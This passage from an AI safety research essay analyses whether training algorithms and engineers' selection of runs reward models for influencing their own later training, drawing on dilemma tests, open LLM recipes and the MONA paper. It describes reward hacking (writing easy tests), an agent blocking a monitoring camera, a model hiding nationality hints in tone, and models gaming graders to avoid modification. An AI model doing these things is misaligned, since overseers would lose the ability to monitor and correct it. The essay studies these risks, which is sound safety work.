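The 2020 tests do not settle this, because their simplest learners have only one or two weights and could not contain a planner. They show that selection can produce behaviour with later benefits without planning. To distinguish planning from habit in a larger network, an experimenter could freeze the weights, describe a new set of payoffs in the input and watch the next action. A planner able to use the description should change its behaviour at once. Habits would persist until training resumed, unless the network had already learned a habit of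 responding to such descriptions.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on designing agents that disregard the future, draws a related distinction between myopic training and myopic reasoning, and warns that the first does not guarantee the second. In the comments, one reader expects policy gradients to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in dilemmas of this kind, but thinks selection among whole policies, as in PBT, could lead them to collude. Another doubts that behavioural incentives alone can reliably train myopia.

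The dilemma test also covers only cases in which immediate and later rewards conflict. Redwood Research argued in 2026 that training probably puts no pressure on reward-seeking systems to ignore distant incentives, because those incentives will tend not to conflict with the immediate ones. Krueger and colleagues' design can also represent cases without conflict, because they varied how much immediate reward an agent loses by cooperating. When it loses none, a myopic update does not push the policy in either direction on average, so an algorithm that passes the original test might still leave in place a preference for later benefits that sacrifices no immediate reward.

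### Applying the test to language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal from a member of the 2020 team, discusses how to run the dilemma with language models. This is difficult because the test was built to compare learning algorithms, and there is no obvious reason to expect a trained model to maximise points in the game. A prompt could tell the model to do so, but the result might depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

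The proposal's preferred test is to fine-tune the model in the game with a discount of zero. Under the proposal, continued cooperation would count as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous and as a reason to hold off deploying it. But a capable model might recognise the test, because the paper is probably in its training data. It might also cooperate only because it is imitating people who plan ahead. A commenter suggests moving the task far from the training data, perhaps by writing it in an invented language.

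OpenAI works on the related question of whether a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A model might do this to keep training from modifying it, a benefit that would come after an update. This work examines the motives of a trained model, whereas the 2020 tests compare the training algorithms that could produce such motives.

Public code reproduces part of the dilemma test. There seems to be no published replication of all three experiments as of October 2026, and no reported results from the language-model proposal.

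### An experiment to separate settings from weights

No published test of this kind appears to have compared a meta-gradient that tunes only hyperparameters with one that also adjusts the policy's weights. Population-based training (PBT) copies both hyperparameters and weights in the basic tests, but only weights in the recommender experiment. The REINFORCE outer loop adjusts only the policy.

The cooperation game is simple enough for this comparison. The tuned setting can again be the training bonus b for cooperating, with each round a separate batch, a discount of zero and an outer loop that scores long-run reward without the bonus. The probability of cooperating, p, starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, an outer step size of 1 for b and 0.2 for p, the average updates predict four different outcomes:

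| Outer loop adjusts | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Always defects after 10 rounds |
| b only | p falls to 0.225 by round 10, then rises to 1 by round 29 |
| p only | p rises steadily to 1 by round 10 |
| b and p | p rises to 1 by round 8 |

The last three versions all end up cooperating, so cooperation alone would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the experimenter could turn off the outer loop and transfer the learned parts to new runs. A new policy trained with the learned bonus should cooperate, because the bonus now exceeds the reward lost by cooperating. A cooperative policy from the version that adjusts only p should go from always cooperating to always defecting in 20 rounds of ordinary updates.

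A second set of runs would use the coin-flip game, in which cooperating brings no later benefit, so all four versions should learn to defect. If one of them still cooperated, something other than the cross-update benefit would be causing it.

If the outer step size for p were smaller than 0.1, the myopic update would outweigh the outer update and the policy would defect, even though the outer gradient still pointed toward cooperation. The experimenter should therefore choose the step sizes carefully and record the outer gradient on each parameter as well as the final behaviour.

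The same comparison could be run with PBT, using one version that copies only learning rates and another that copies only weights. Jaderberg and colleagues made this comparison to measure performance. Testing the recommender with larger networks would require a control in which users change at the same pace but independently of the recommendations, so that extra accuracy could not come from influencing them.

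## What published training recipes for language models do

Most of the agents described so far are small, and researchers gave them an outer loop on purpose. Whether similar incentives arise in large language models depends on how developers train them, and some developers of open models publish enough detail to check.

### The updates in three open recipes

Developers usually train a language model to imitate text first and then apply reinforcement learning to answers it generates itself. For the second part, many use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents. The model writes G answers to one prompt, and a program or a second model gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average:

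A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G)/G

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, and the update makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model with public training data, uses this formula. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

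*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ordinary first-order training. Each update is a policy-gradient step whose advantages come only from the current batch, so an answer gets no credit for how its update affects later answers.

Subtracting the group average also removes a complication Carlsmith raised, which is that a good starting position might reinforce whatever policy led to it. If every answer to a prompt earns an extra point because of earlier behaviour, the average also rises by a point, so the advantages stay the same. This cancellation holds in every batch in GRPO, whereas it held only on average for the one-parameter agent.

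*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. The developers then combined more than ten teachers through *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes text and each update moves its next-word probabilities towards a teacher's. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar final stage, whose teachers are *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the model, from its own earlier stages. This recovers skills that later training had weakened. In GLM-5's version, the advantage of each word is

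stop-gradient[ log π_teacher − log π_θ ]

The training is first-order because this loss contains no score taken after the update, which a meta-gradient would need. Removing the stop-gradient would not change this. It would add the term −∇_θ log π_θ to the update, and that term averages to zero over text sampled from the current model.

Some published recipes let a model influence its own later training. Olmo 3's developers had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times before reinforcement learning, and removed prompts that it solved more than 62.5% of the time. A model that failed easy prompts would keep them in its training set, but no update rewards it for doing so. In DeepSeek-V4, the same network writes answers and judges the ones that a program cannot check, so an update that changes its judgement also changes the rewards in later batches. *DeepSeek-V4* describes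 training the model's judging with reinforcement learning, but does not describe giving an answer credit for its effect on later judgements.

Rewards can also arrive after an update without creating an incentive to influence that update. Olmo 3's learner updates the weights while other machines are still generating answers. An answer unfinished at that point is not yet in the training data, so it cannot affect the update.

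Closed laboratories do not publish comparable accounts of their objectives, their stop-gradients or the number of runs they compare. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes the training algorithm for its Gemini models only as a policy gradient and omits other details as proprietary. The evidence for first-order training therefore comes from open models, so extending it to closed ones is a guess.

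### Outer loops made of engineers' choices

Engineers who compare several runs and keep the best one also form an outer loop, even without a meta-gradient. *Olmo 3* and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describe several such choices:

| Choice | What it changes | Number of options or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3: learning rate for imitation training | A setting, and which weights continue | One sweep |
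| Olmo 3: learning rate and amount of data for preference tuning | Settings, and which weights continue | One sweep |
| Olmo 3: data for reinforcement learning | A setting | One final mixture |
| Olmo 3: length of the reinforcement learning run | A setting | One extension, from 750 to 2,300 steps |
| Olmo 3: merging checkpoints | Weights | Three merges of two or three checkpoints |
| German–English model: merging checkpoints | Weights | 22 merges, none adopted |

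Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints into one model, usually by averaging them, so it dilutes a trait that only one checkpoint has.

After each sweep, Olmo 3's developers compared the candidates on benchmarks, tried them on a set of informal questions, and began the next stage from the result. This resembles the copying step in population-based training (PBT), but it happens once per stage instead of every few updates.

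The developers also ran the sweeps in stages where the policy had the least influence over its data. In imitation and preference training, the text comes from people and other models. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own text, but the developers found these runs too slow and expensive to test every option. They ran trials on individual datasets, watched the first 500 to 1,000 steps and used the results to choose the data. The trials started from an earlier checkpoint than the final run, which used the data they had selected but none of their weights.

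Such choices partly select for luck. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) finds that most papers on this kind of reinforcement learning don't specify how they chose a checkpoint. In its own experiments, reporting the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the proposed methods. Olmo 3's developers also found that scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same model, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge.

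*GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges an agent's past checkpoints during training and uses the merged model as a teacher for the next stretch of reinforcement learning. The agent's current weights can therefore affect its future updates, as with DeepSeek-V4's judging, but an incentive would also require something that rewards the weights for that effect.

### Whether engineers' tuning is strong enough to matter

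Even weak selection could favour choices with later benefits, because engineers judge a choice after the training that follows it. *Olmo 3* reports, for example, that reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed preference tuning than when it followed imitation training directly. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 83.9 to 80.6 after preference tuning, then rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning.

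The IFEval score fell after preference tuning, so an engineer who looked only at that score would have dropped the stage. Most of the other scores rose immediately, so an engineer who looked at all of them would probably have kept it. The engineers chose the sequence of stages, and nothing rewarded the model's weights for a drop in score.

The main reply is that recipes involve too few choices between candidates to produce a cross-update incentive in the weights. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a tendency that pays off only after later updates. The chance that at least one of 22 independent candidates has it is only 20%. Merges of the same few checkpoints are far from independent, so their chance would be lower.

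A trait that varies among all the candidates is easier to select for, but choosing one candidate still changes it little. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 22 candidates is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. If the trait has a correlation of 0.1 with the score, choosing that candidate raises the trait by about 0.19 standard deviations. Three such choices, with fresh variation each time, would raise it by less than 0.6 standard deviations. By comparison, the recommender experiment with PBT had 30 rounds of copying in its first 300 steps.

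Gradient training can also undo the effects of selection. If a trait lowers immediate reward, hundreds of first-order updates train against it between one selection and the next. They would not train against a trait that leaves reward unchanged, so engineers' tuning seems more likely to preserve harmless-looking tendencies than to teach a model to sacrifice reward.

Counting only one team's choices leaves out earlier selection across the field. Olmo 3's developers adopted several changes to GRPO that other teams had already tested, including a higher limit on how far an update can raise a word's probability. The recipe therefore draws on many more comparisons than the team made itself. Developers used these comparisons to select learning rules, which are passed on to new models without the old models' weights.

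Behaviour can also pass between models when one is trained on text another wrote. Olmo 3 learned to reason partly from text written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If developers repeatedly choose successful models as teachers, they could spread those models' behaviours, including behaviours that helped in later training. No experiment in these reports tests this.

### Meta-gradients for language models

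The clearest large-scale use of meta-gradients is in choosing training data. The method in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* differentiates a trained model's final score with respect to the choice of examples. It was tested on DataComp-small, a competition to select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its improvement over the baseline was twice as large as the previous leader's. When used to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small language model, it outperformed other selection methods and training on all the data.

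In both cases, the outer loop tunes the training set. It favours examples whose benefits appear after many updates, but the model doesn't write those examples, so its weights can't affect later training by changing the data.

Some reinforcement learning methods for language models tune smaller parts of the loss. AMFT, for example, tunes the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning. *λ-GRPO* (2025) learns a parameter λ that sets how much answers of different lengths count in the update. It adjusts λ by gradient descent, apparently on the current training loss, which would make this ordinary learning rather than a meta-gradient method.

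The difference affects what λ can learn. Suppose two answers have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, with weights w and 1 − w. Before any change to the policy, their weighted sum is w − 0.5, which rises with w. A parameter trained on this sum can improve it by giving more weight to the kinds of answers that already succeed. A meta-gradient would instead depend on whether that weighting makes the updated policy better.

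*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses gradients to add a bonus to the reward in GRPO, which treats all correct answers to a prompt alike when the reward is simply right or wrong. To set the bonus, the method compares correct answers with examples called anchors, using the gradient of each. It calculates these gradients only through the model's output layer to save computation. No part of the reward is learned, and the method doesn't differentiate through an update.

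Even so, the bonus might create a cross-update incentive. The paper calls its method gradient-aligned rewards, which suggests that an answer gets a larger bonus when its gradient aligns with the anchors' gradients. This would resemble the dot product that Rothfuss and colleagues used to credit early experience. Training on such an answer would also make the anchors more likely, so the bonus would reward the model for writing useful training text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* gives a similar reward by measuring the result of fine-tuning. The cross-update incentive is an inference, and a simpler explanation is that the bonus favours answers that resemble the anchors.

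### What MONA assumes about outer loops

Much language-model training already has a short horizon. In an interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of the researchers who developed MONA, called current training on human feedback "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimises a single response. MONA applies the same idea to agents that take several steps. It trains each step to maximise

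r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's *approval*, a judgement of how useful the action will be later.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's reward, so the model learned to write easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that the developers had held back. A model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

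*MONA* proves that its objective gives an agent no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. The proof uses a causal diagram of one episode. When choosing an action, the agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of effects runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's objective. MONA removes later rewards from the objective, so no such chain runs through later steps.

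The diagram contains no weight updates or outer loop. One can infer from this that the guarantee assumes no outer loop selects weights based on later outcomes. If engineers trained many agents with MONA and repeatedly copied the weights of those with the highest total reward, an early action could affect the final reward and therefore which weights were copied. This selection could favour agents that write easy tests, although no individual update would reward them for it.

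Tuning the horizon would cause a different problem. *MONA* describes a version that counts the next M steps of reward before adding the approval. In the paper's grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 on all other steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. Agents with short horizons push in one box, while agents with longer horizons learn to block the camera.

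If an outer loop tuned M on total reward, it would favour a horizon long enough for the agent to block the camera, as long as the second box took fewer than 100 extra steps. The policy would learn to block the camera through ordinary updates, just as the policy in the cooperation game learned to cooperate after the outer loop raised γ.

Which horizon an outer loop favours depends on what it measures. In the programming task, an outer loop that scored code on the held-back tests would favour MONA's short horizon, whereas one that used the measured reward would favour the longer one. But MONA's developers designed it for cases where the overseer has no reliable tests. Agents with longer horizons also don't always earn more. In a small example from the paper's appendix, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

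Engineers could also keep the horizon fixed and tune the approval, which would serve as the bonus b in the cooperation game. An overseer who expects cooperation to help can set b above 1/2, so that the policy acts on the overseer's forecast. If an outer loop sets b from long-run reward instead, the policy follows whatever raised that reward, even if no one understands why.

The MONA paper tests a related leak without an outer loop. One model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model then made the loan decision. When approval of the summary depended on the result of that decision, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

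Lindner advises using an analysis of possible threats and tests of the overseer to choose the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm. This rule doesn't use the final reward, so it avoids the tuning problem unless engineers later relax it because runs with longer horizons score better.
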